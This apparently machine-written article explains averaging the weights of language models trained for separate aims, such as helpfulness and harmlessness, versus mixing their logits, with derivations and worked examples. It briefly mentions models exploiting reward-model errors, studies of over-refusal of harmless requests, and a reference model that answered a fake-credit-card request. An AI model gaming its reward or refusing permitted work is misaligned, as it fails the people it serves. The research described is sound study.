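# Averaging Model Weights or Mixing Model Outputs to Balance Alignment Objectives

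## What are the two ways to combine models trained for different aims?

Developers usually want a language model to meet several standards at once, such as answering questions fully and refusing to help with crimes. One approach is to train a separate copy of the model for each aim and combine the copies afterwards. Weight averaging combines them into a single new model by averaging their weights, the numbers that make up each copy. Output mixing runs all the copies on the same text and blends their predictions of what comes next. With either method, the developer can set the balance between the aims after training.

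### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of a course on training such models that text comes in tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and that the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The model builds an answer by repeating this prediction, one token at a time. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. The model uses the same list of numbers, called parameters or weights, at every position. This list is usually written θ and has billions of entries in a modern model.

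For every token that could come next, the model computes a score, its logit. Write f(x; θ) for the full list of logits that a model with parameters θ computes after the text x. A formula with the name softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / (sum of exp(logit) over all tokens)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

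### Training for one aim

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, describe the usual training as three stages: pre-training on a large body of text, supervised fine-tuning, and then training to maximise a reward. The reward normally comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers train it on pairs of answers to score the answer people preferred above the one they rejected.

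A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model that maximises the reward alone may come to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the supervised fine-tuned one. For prompts x and the model's own answers y, training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

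where r is the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on answers that are rare under the reference model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty: a large β holds the model close to where it started. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursue the same objective straight from the pairs of answers, with no separate reward model. A model that comes out of such a run with a single aim is an objective-specific model.

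### Why one aim gets in the way of another

Aims need balancing when the answer that scores best for one doesn't score best for another. This is often the case with helpfulness and harmlessness, the pair that most of this research uses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, notes that the two "often stand in opposition" and describes collecting a separate set of human comparisons for each. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Of two answers, the more complete and better organised one ranks higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

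*Blind Refusal* (2026) cites Cui and colleagues, who tested 32 leading models in 2025 and found that those with higher safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, also found the conflict inside reward models. They trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, some for helpfulness, some for harmlessness and some for both. Of the test items that at least one single-aim model judged correctly, the mixed model also judged about 57% correctly on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This is a strict measure, because when two single-aim models pick opposite answers from a pair, one of them must be right, so the item counts. The aims do not always conflict. On tests full of answers that look helpful but mislead, the harmlessness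 models did better than the helpfulness models.

### Preference weights and the retraining baseline

Someone therefore has to decide how much each aim counts, by setting preference weights w₁, …, w_N that are non-negative and sum to one. The objective is then to maximise the weighted reward w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N, again with the KL penalty.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares a model's replies under different weights on harmlessness and helpfulness. When a user asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused in one sentence with 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness. With equal weights, it still declined but offered to write a romantic scene with more attention to character. When another user asked for ordinary personal advice, the model gave the same core advice under both settings, in a somewhat different tone.

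An outcome lies on the Pareto front if no alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Changing the weights should move the model along this front, from very cautious at one end to very forthcoming at the other. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, since better data or a better algorithm could push it outward. Rame and colleagues therefore compare methods under one fixed training procedure.

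The direct way to reach a chosen point is to fix the reward weights and then train on the weighted reward. This is the retraining baseline, which the literature calls multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL, or MORLHF when the rewards come from human feedback). But every new set of weights needs a new training run. With weights in steps of one tenth, two aims require 11 runs and three aims require 66, whereas training one model per aim takes two or three runs. A coarser grid would need fewer runs, but Rame and colleagues point out that a small change in preferences can greatly change the best solution.

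### The two operations in symbols

Let θ₁, …, θ_N be the parameters of N objective-specific models that all started from the same reference model. The two operations are:

- Weight averaging: f(x; w₁θ₁ + … + w_Nθ_N)
- Logit mixing: w₁f(x; θ₁) + … + w_N f(x; θ_N)

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares these expressions for equal mixing weights. Weight averaging sums the parameters before the network runs, while logit mixing sums the outputs afterwards. The order would make no difference if logits were a linear function of the parameters. In a neural network they are not, because each layer's parameters act on the previous layer's output, with non-linear steps in between.

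Logit mixing is one form of output mixing. Another, probability averaging, applies softmax to each model first and then takes the weighted mean, w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, as *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) explains, and subtracting such a constant does not change the softmax output. Mixing logits therefore multiplies the models' probabilities instead of adding them. The mixed probability of a token is proportional to p₁^w₁ × … × p_N^w_N, a geometric mean that softmax rescales to sum to one.

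Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the answer can start with only three possible tokens. "Bleach" starts a direct list, "Sorry" starts a refusal, and "For" starts a sentence such as "For your safety, keep bleach away from acids". The results below use invented probabilities and equal weights.

| First token | Helpful model | Harmless model | Probability averaging | Logit mixing |
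|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 84% | 1% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Sorry | 1% | 84% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| For | 15% | 15% | 15% | 45% |

Probability averaging works like picking one of the models at random to supply each token. Logit mixing in effect multiplies the models' probabilities, so it favours tokens that are moderately likely under both models over tokens that either model considers very unlikely.

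Experiments outside preference training have given conflicting results on whether it is better to average probabilities or logits. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, combined ten specialised versions of the small language model Phi-2 and got lower error from averaging probabilities. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging logits was the most accurate method for groups of two to eight classifiers that each handle one type of input. This held at every group size, though adjusting each model's confidence before averaging the probabilities narrowed the gap. For models trained for different objectives, the KL penalty provides a separate argument for averaging logits.

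The table cannot include a column for weight averaging, because the result depends on the two models' parameters and cannot be calculated from their output probabilities alone.

### One prompt, followed through each method

With weight averaging, the developer combines the two objective-specific models before the question about cleaners arrives, replacing each pair of corresponding parameters with its weighted mean and saving the result as a single model the size of one original. The software then answers the question as it would with any language model, converting the model's logits to probabilities, picking a token, and repeating with that token added to the text until the answer is complete. To change the balance, the developer averages the original parameters again in different proportions, with no further training.

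Logit mixing keeps both models loaded while generating an answer. For each token, the software runs both models on the question and the answer so far, multiplies each model's logits by its preference weight, adds the results and uses the sum to pick the next token. It appends that token to the text for both models, so each continues from text it might not have produced alone. Running both models for every token is the method's main computational burden. Logit mixing doesn't create a new model to save. To change the balance, the developer changes the preference weights and leaves both models unchanged.

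Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) named this second procedure multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. At each step, their algorithm raises each model's probability for a token to the power of that model's preference weight, multiplies the results, and picks the token with the largest product. They also derive a general rule for several kinds of penalty that reduces to logit mixing when the penalty is KL.

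### The rewarded soup and the condition behind it

Rame and colleagues call their version of weight averaging a rewarded soup. The recipe runs as follows:

1. Train one model per reward, all from the same starting model.
2. Average their parameters with many different sets of coefficients, test each average on held-out examples, and keep the one that best serves the user's preferences.
3. Answer new prompts with that single averaged model.

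The coefficients in step 2 need not equal the preference weights. Coefficients multiply parameters while preference weights multiply rewards, so a coefficient of 0.3 may favor an aim more or less than a preference weight of 0.3 does. In Rame and colleagues' image-captioning experiments, using the preference weights as coefficients came close to the best choice.

Averaging weights works only if the models that lie between the trained ones are also good, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines it using the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Two models have the property if, everywhere on the straight line between their parameters, the loss exceeds that of the worse model by no more than a small tolerance. Rame and colleagues use a stricter version for several rewards, in which every reward at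 an in-between point must be at least the weighted mean of that reward at the ends.

The main reason to expect weight averaging to work is that the models share a starting model. Networks trained from separate random starts can learn the same features but store them in a different order, so averaging their weights combines unrelated parts. Fine-tuning from a common model tends to keep matching features in the same positions.

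### From ensembles to multi-objective decoding

Mixing predictions is a much older idea than averaging weights. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models by voting or pooling, were already a standard tool in the 1990s. Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks looked far less promising. Wortsman and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment in which Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random start but with the data in a different order. The averaged network did no better than guessing. When the pair had shared the first part of training, averaging did not reduce accuracy.

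*Model soups* built on this in 2022. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large image classifier 58 times with different settings, and a selection procedure kept 14 of the versions. The average of those 14 reached 90.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, a record at the time, and took no more computation to run than one model. However, all 58 versions were trained for the same task. Rewarded soups extended this to models trained on different rewards in 2023, with language experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Multi-objective decoding followed in 2024, with tests mostly on LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

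Weight averaging has since become a routine part of building language models, according to Song and Zheng. However, *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that merging single-objective models often produces sharp trade-offs, and attributes this to the models drifting out of the region of parameters they once shared. It proposes training each model on a mixture of data weighted toward its own objective but including the others. The paper tests this only with supervised fine-tuning of two small models, so it is unclear how well the method would work for models trained on rewards.

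Rame and colleagues argue that averaging weights works because it approximates mixing predictions, as long as the models' parameters stay close together. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the KL penalty, the best model for a weighted reward is not always a weighted average of the objective-specific models' parameters. They can both be right, since the approximation may fail when the parameters are further apart. This leaves open whether weight averaging and logit mixing lead to the same model.

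## Why should mixing logits give the intended trade-off?

The case for mixing logits rests on the KL penalty. If developers train every objective-specific model with this penalty, from the same reference model and with the same β, then the best possible model for each reward has a simple formula that contains the exponential of the reward. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, the best model for a weighted sum of rewards is a weighted product of the objective-specific models, which is what logit mixing computes.

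### The best model for one reward

Suppose that a model could assign any probabilities at all to the possible answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, then finds the best model for a given prompt x as follows:

1. Write the KL penalty out as an average. The quantity to maximise becomes the average, over answers y drawn from π, of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].
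2. Divide by −β. Maximising the first quantity is the same as minimising the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.
3. Define a new model, π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.
4. Substitute π\* into the second step. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x).

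Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so only the KL term matters. That term is never negative and reaches zero only at π = π\*, so the best model is π\* itself:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by β, the best model makes that answer about 2.7 times as likely as the other. When β is small, small differences in reward change the probabilities a lot.

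Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty keeps some probability on other answers, which is essential for combining models.

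The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can thus recover the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so doesn't affect how the answers rank.

### From a sum of rewards to a product of models

Now take N objective-specific models, each the best one for its own reward R_i. The developer wants the best model for w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N, which the retraining baseline would seek with a new training run. By the formula, this model is proportional to π_ref · exp((w₁R₁ + … + w_N R_N)/β). Replacing each R_i/β with log(π_i/π_ref), and dropping the constants, gives

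π_w ∝ π_ref · (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ · … · (π_N/π_ref)^w_N

The reference model appears once at the front and is then divided out w₁ + … + w_N times. Since the weights sum to one, it disappears:

π_w ∝ π₁^w₁ · … · π_N^w_N

This is the normalised geometric mean that logit mixing produces. To mix logits, a developer needs only the trained models and the preference weights, not the reward models or the reference model. The result is exact for the probabilities of whole answers, but the software approximates it by mixing one token at a time. The result also assumes that the models share the same β. If their values differ, the mixture is the best model for a different set of weights.

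### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: blunt help, a refusal, and careful help. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Blunt help gets a reward of 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, a refusal gets 0 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and careful help gets 1.5 for both.

For the helpful model, exp(2), exp(0) and exp(1.5) are 7.39, 1 and 4.48. Dividing each by their sum, 12.87, gives the probabilities in the table. The harmless model has the same numbers with the first two swapped.

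| Answer | Rewards (helpful, harmless) | Helpful model | Harmless model | Logit mixing | Probability averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt help | 2, 0 | 0.574 | 0.078 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
| Refusal | 0, 2 | 0.078 | 0.574 | 0.274 | 0.326 |
| Careful help | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.452 | 0.348 |

With equal preference weights, the combined rewards are 1, 1 and 1.5. The formula gives 2.72, 2.72 and 4.48, which rescale to the exact optimum of 0.274, 0.274 and 0.452. Logit mixing gives the same probabilities without using the rewards. The square root of 0.574 × 0.078 is 0.211, the square root of 0.348 × 0.348 is 0.348, and 0.211, 0.211 and 0.348 rescale to the optimum. On the training objective, average reward minus the penalty, logit mixing scores 1.196 and probability averaging scores 1.174.

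Logit mixing favours careful help because it takes the geometric mean of the two models' ratios between answers. The helpful model mildly favours blunt help, making it 1.65 times as likely as careful help. The harmless model strongly favours careful help, making it 4.48 times as likely as blunt help. The mixture therefore makes careful help √(4.48/1.65) ≈ 1.65 times as likely as blunt help. Probability averaging largely discards the harmless model's strong preference, and would still give blunt help a probability of 0.287 if that model gave it zero.

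The difference grows as the penalty weakens. With the same rewards and β at 0.25, each single-aim model gives careful help a probability of only 12%, because it now concentrates on the response its own reward scores highest. Averaging the two models' probabilities therefore also gives 12%, while mixing their logits gives 79%, which is again the exact optimum.

Logit mixing does not always put the compromise first. If careful help earned only 0.8 on each reward, its combined reward would be below the 1 earned by the other two answers. With β back at 1, logit mixing would then give careful help 29% and the other answers 35% each. This is also the correct result, since the developer asked for the highest weighted reward, not for moderation itself.

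### Other penalties lead to other mixing rules

KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each one measures how far π has moved from π_ref by averaging f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers from the reference model, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended direct preference optimisation to other f-divergences, partly because the usual KL penalty tends to make a model's answers less varied.

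The reasoning about rewards carries over. For a suitable f, the reward equals β f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where f′ is the derivative of f. One can therefore recover each reward from its model, take the weighted sum, and convert the result back into a model. Shi and colleagues base multi-objective decoding on this idea. Their general rule is to choose the answer with the highest value of

π_ref · (f′)⁻¹( w₁ f′(π₁/π_ref) + … + w_N f′(π_N/π_ref) )

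where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′. For the KL penalty, f′(u) is log u + 1 and its inverse is exp(v − 1). The ones cancel because the weights sum to one, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of a product, and the reference model drops out as before. What remains is π₁^w₁ · … · π_N^w_N, so the rule reduces to logit mixing.

A different penalty gives a different kind of mean. Swapping the two models inside the KL divergence makes f(u) = −log u and gives a weighted harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive than the geometric mean to a low probability from any one model. The chi-squared penalty, f(u) = (u − 1)², gives the ordinary weighted mean, which is probability averaging. The right way to mix therefore depends on the penalty used in training, and logit mixing suits models trained with the usual KL penalty, as most are.

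### Why the penalty must keep every answer possible

In the chi-squared case, a reward can be recovered only while the answer still has some probability. Under the KL penalty, f′(u) falls towards minus infinity as u approaches zero, so no finite reward can remove an answer completely. Functions whose derivative is undefined at zero are called barrier functions. The derivative of the chi-squared function at zero is −2, so any reward below a certain cut-off reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero. We then can't tell from the trained model whether the reward was just below the cut-off or far below it.

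Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that has no penalty. Answer A earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and answer B earns the reverse. One of two other answers, C and D, earns 0.5 on both rewards, and the other earns 0 on both. The first model always gives A and the second always gives B, regardless of whether C or D is better. With equal weights, the best answer is the one that earns 0.5 on both rewards, but it is impossible to tell from the two models whether that is C or D.

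They turn this into a general theorem that covers weight averaging as well as output mixing. Without a barrier function, any method that uses only the trained models and the reference model can fall arbitrarily far short of the best achievable reward for some choice of rewards. Wang and colleagues list the common penalties that meet the condition: KL in either direction, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1. Total variation and chi-squared do not meet it.

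### How multi-objective decoding searches for an answer

For the KL penalty, the normalising constant only rescales the probabilities, so it doesn't affect which answer is most likely. For other penalties, the constant is inside (f′)⁻¹, and computing it would require a sum over every possible answer. Shi and colleagues leave it out and justify the simpler rule using a different problem, which is to find the answer most likely under the reference model among all those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold.

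They prove that the answer with the highest value under their rule solves this problem for some threshold. If another answer had at least the same weighted reward and a higher probability under the reference model, it would also have a higher value under the rule, which contradicts the choice of the first answer. However, the threshold is whatever reward the chosen answer earns, so the developer cannot set it in advance. The theorem rules out answers that are worse on both counts, but it doesn't guarantee a particular balance between reward and probability.

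In practice, the algorithm keeps a fixed number of partial answers. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, computes the value of each extension, and keeps the best ones. It stops when the answers end or reach a maximum length, and returns the one with the highest value. With a single partial answer, it simply picks the best token at each step.

The algorithm therefore returns the highest-valued answer it finds rather than sampling. In the three-answer example, it would give careful help every time, not 45% of the time. A developer who wants the full mixture can sample from the mixed probabilities instead.

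### What happens when the models are imperfect

The formulas assume that each single-aim model is the exact optimum for its reward, but real training does not reach that optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that common algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise only approximations of the objective. Korbak and colleagues also note that the network's architecture may be unable to represent the optimum.

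Shi and colleagues put a limit on the damage. Let p_i be the exact optimum for reward i, and π_i the model that training actually produced. They make two assumptions:

- For every prompt and every possible answer, the log-probabilities under p_i and π_i differ by at most L.
- The divergences KL(π_ref ‖ π_i) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_i) are at most C.

The logit mixture of the trained models then falls short of the best model for the weighted reward by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. Multiplying this bound by β converts it to units of reward.

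Shi and colleagues regard C as a small constant, since the penalty and early stopping keep the models close to the reference model. The first assumption alone gives a tighter bound of 2L, so the second isn't needed. If each model's log-probabilities are off by at most L, so is their weighted mean. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one shifts the logarithms by at most another L. The shortfall is an average of these differences, so it cannot exceed 2L.

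L is hard to keep small because it must cover the worst error on any answer, however rare. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small errors can build up. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The tighter bound would then allow a shortfall of 4, or 0.4 in reward if β is 0.1. The theorem shows that mixing cannot magnify small errors into large ones, but it is too loose to predict how well a real mixture will perform, which has to be measured by experiment.

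Shi and colleagues also apply logit mixing to models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, with no explicit reward. They assume that this training implicitly optimises some reward under a KL penalty. The assumption is weak, because any model is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref). Mixing then gives the right balance between these implied rewards. However, a coding model's implied reward may not match what a developer means by good code.

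### Decoding-time realignment: changing the strength of one aim

Logit mixing can also adjust how strongly a single objective shapes a model. If the reward is always zero, only the penalty for departing from the reference model remains, so the reference model is optimal. Mixing a trained model with its reference model is therefore ordinary logit mixing with one of the two rewards set to zero.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, call this method DeRa. It computes the next-token probabilities as

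softmax( λ · (logits of the trained model) + (1 − λ) · (logits of the reference model) )

By the product rule, the mixture is the best model for the reward λr with penalty β. Dividing the objective by λ doesn't change which model is best, so the mixture is also the best model for the reward r with penalty β/λ. DeRa thus imitates a model trained with a different β. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and setting it to 0.5 imitates training with twice the penalty. In the three-answer example, λ = 0.5 changes the helpful model's probabilities from 57%, 8% and 35% to 47%, 17% and 36%.

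Values of λ above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training. The reference model then has a negative weight, and the mixture extrapolates beyond the trained model. The algebra still holds for perfect models, but with real ones λ multiplies every difference between the two sets of logits, including those caused by training errors.

Liu and colleagues also derive a version for several rewards in which the weights need not sum to one. The reference model gets the remaining weight, so weights of 0.3 and 0.3 leave 0.4 for it. A developer can therefore set the balance between the rewards separately from their overall strength.

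### How closely DeRa matches retraining

With DeRa, researchers can test the theory directly by retraining a model at β/λ and comparing it with the mixture. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 with models that are small or old by current standards.

The simplest test of DeRa used T5-small, a text-to-text model, with an artificial reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for any other length. The researchers trained one model with β = 0.1 and varied λ to produce the mixtures, then retrained a separate model for each setting as a comparison. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar distributions of summary lengths. As the length reward rose, summary quality fell for both, so DeRa also reproduced the harm from optimizing a poor reward.

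In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used T5-Large to summarise Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human preferences. They tried six values of λ from 0.5 to 10, corresponding to β from 0.2 down to 0.01. Google's PaLM 2 compared pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had broadly similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

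DeRa matched retraining less well when Liu and colleagues measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability to the summary that people preferred. The two methods agreed closely for small λ but diverged as λ grew. A mixture can evidently produce summaries about as good as a retrained model's while assigning noticeably different probabilities.

They also looked at individual answers from Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the reference model gave instructions. At λ = 1/6 the mixture disapproved but offered a general overview, at λ = 1 it advised against the idea, and at λ = 10 the warning began to lose coherence. In a similar demonstration, PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. Low values of λ produced invented content, λ = 2 produced a faithful rewrite, and λ = 5 produced verbatim copying mixed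 with nonsense.

Liu and colleagues then used DeRa to guide retraining. They varied λ for Zephyr-7B from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. The score was close to its peak at both λ = 0.5 and λ = 1. They retrained the model with a stronger penalty, β = 0.2 instead of 0.1, reasoning that this would preserve more of the reference model's skill at mathematics. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 30.02%, against 12.74% for the original, recovering most of the drop from the reference model's 36.47%. These results show that DeRa can help find a good β, but they don't show that the mixture itself would score the same, because they come from the retrained model. Averaging the two models' parameters instead of their logits also gave usable models,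 but with lower MT-Bench scores.

### Later tests of stronger settings

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, tested DeRa at λ = 2 on four newer models, each trained with DPO. The table compares DeRa with the DPO model alone (λ = 1). It shows win rates on two benchmarks of answers to open-ended requests, with the AlpacaEval 2 rates adjusted for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO alone | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa | Arena-Hard, DPO alone | Arena-Hard, DeRa |
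|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

Extrapolation clearly helped the two larger models. Results for the two smaller ones were mixed, and their AlpacaEval entries for DeRa are identical to the second decimal, including the unadjusted win rate, so one of them may be a copying error. The results show that a stronger push towards the reward can help, but not that DeRa matches retraining, because Zhu and colleagues did not retrain any model with half the penalty.

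They also trained a single model to reproduce the mixed predictions, which avoids running two models for every answer. The reference model was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the other was DeepScaleR, the same model trained further on mathematics problems. At λ = 1.5, the new model scored 41.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.5% for DeepScaleR, and its answers were slightly shorter. At λ = 10, its answers were much shorter, but its accuracy fell to 29.6%.

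The most systematic comparison with retraining comes from image generation. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) adapted DeRa to diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise in many steps. They trained the image generator SDXL at six values of β from 500 to 10,000, then used each model in turn to approximate the others on 500 prompts. For λ between 0 and 1, the approximations' scores on three automatic measures of image quality and fit to the prompt differed from the retrained models' scores by less than 0.5% on average.

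That figure is less impressive than it looks because the scores barely change with β. On PickScore, a measure of how much people would like an image, the six retrained models ranged only from 0.2273 to 0.2314. It is fairer to compare the error with this range. Interpolation still does well by this measure, with a largest error of about 8% of the range when the model with β = 2,000 is used to approximate stronger penalties. Extrapolation does much worse, with an error of about 73% when the same model is used to approximate β = 500, which requires λ = 4.

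Like token-by-token mixing, DeRaDiff applies the product rule to individual steps, although the theory is about whole outputs. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) avoids this approximation for image generators by defining the training objective for individual steps. Models trained for one objective each can then be combined exactly, for any preference weights and without further training.

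## When does averaging weights give nearly the same predictions as mixing logits?

Averaging weights and mixing logits give nearly the same predictions when the logits change almost linearly along the straight line between the models' parameters. This is most likely when the models are close together, as they often are after short fine-tuning from the same starting model. The difference between the two methods grows roughly with the square of the distance between the models.

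### Why the first-order terms cancel

Two models, each trained for a different objective, have parameters θ₁ and θ₂ and weights 1 − α and α. If δ = θ₂ − θ₁, the averaged parameters are θ̄ = θ₁ + αδ, so θ₁ = θ̄ − αδ and θ₂ = θ̄ + (1 − α)δ.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Fix a text and write f(θ) for the logits that parameters θ produce after it. Let S be the slope of the logits at θ̄ along the line between the models, and C their curvature there, counting the whole distance from θ₁ to θ₂ as one unit. Then

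f(θ₁) ≈ f(θ̄) − αS + α²C/2

f(θ₂) ≈ f(θ̄) + (1 − α)S + (1 − α)²C/2

To mix the logits, multiply the first line by 1 − α and the second by α, and add them. The slope terms are −α(1 − α)S and +α(1 − α)S, which cancel. The curvature terms add up, leaving

mixed logits − averaged model's logits ≈ α(1 − α)/2 · C

The factor α(1 − α)/2 is largest at equal weights, where it is 0.125. It falls to 0.045 when one model has 90% of the weight and to zero when one model has all of it. Distance enters through C, which equals δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the logits. Doubling δ multiplies C by four if H stays the same.

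C has one entry for each possible next token. If all the entries were equal, the gap would add the same constant to every logit, and softmax would remove it. The gap therefore affects predictions only to the extent that it differs between tokens.

The same cancellation happens with more than two models, because the weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero. The remaining term is half the weighted average of (θ_i − θ̄)ᵀH(θ_i − θ̄) over the models.

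Rame and colleagues give this argument as Lemma 4 in the appendix to *Rewarded soups*. They expand each model's predictions to first order around the averaged parameters and show that the remaining error is on the order of the squared distance between the models. They then extend the result to rewards, reasoning that nearly equal predictions earn nearly equal rewards. The lemma describes how the error shrinks as the models get closer, but it doesn't establish how close they must be, because it doesn't bound the curvature. The extension to rewards is safer when answers are sampled, because their average reward changes smoothly with the logits. If the model's most likely token is always chosen instead, a tiny change in the logits can produce a different answer.

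Wortsman and colleagues show that, however far apart the two models are, the gap between the averaged model's logits and the mixed logits exactly equals a weighted total of the logits' curvature along the line joining the models. The weight rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak at the averaged model, and it adds up to α(1 − α)/2. If the curvature is constant along the line, this gives the Taylor formula exactly. If it varies, curvature near the averaged model counts most, and curvatures in opposite directions can offset each other.

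### Cases where the two methods agree exactly

If the logits are linear in the parameters, their curvature is zero, so the two methods give the same predictions however far apart the models' weights are. Ordinary language models are not linear in all their parameters, but some pairs of models differ only in parameters that affect the logits linearly.

The main example is a pair of models that differ only in the final linear layer, which multiplies the network's last internal features, h(x), by a matrix W to get the logits. Both models compute the same h(x), so mixing the logits gives (1 − α)W₁h(x) + αW₂h(x). Averaging the weights gives ((1 − α)W₁ + αW₂)h(x), which is equal. A developer who froze everything except this layer during training could therefore average the models and get exactly the logit mixture while running only one model.

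This works only if the output matrix shares no weights with the rest of the network. Wortsman and colleagues point out that many language models use the same weights in the output layer and in the embedding layer, which turns incoming tokens into numbers. In such a model, changing the output matrix also changes h(x), so the logits are no longer linear in that matrix.

### A network with two parameters

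A small example shows how the gap arises when layers act on each other's output. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, so an input of 1 gives the output f = ab. The reference model has a = b = 1. One fine-tuned model has (a, b) = (1 + d, 1) and the other has (a, b) = (1, 1 + d), so both output 1 + d, but each changes a different layer.

With equal weights, mixing the outputs gives 1 + d. Averaging the parameters gives (1 + d/2, 1 + d/2), whose output is (1 + d/2)². Each layer keeps half of its change, and the product of these halves makes the averaged model overshoot by d²/4. The Taylor formula gives the same answer, since the curvature along the line is −2d² and one eighth of that is −d²/4.

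To see the effect on probabilities, let f be the logit of one token and let its only competitor have a logit of 0.

| d | Mixed logit | Averaged model's logit | Size of gap | Competitor's probability, mixing | Competitor's probability, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1025 | 0.0025 | 24.97% | 24.93% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 1.80% | 0.19% |

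At d = 0.1 the difference is negligible. At d = 3 the averaged model makes the competitor about nine times less likely than the mixture does, which could matter a lot if the competitor were the start of a refusal.

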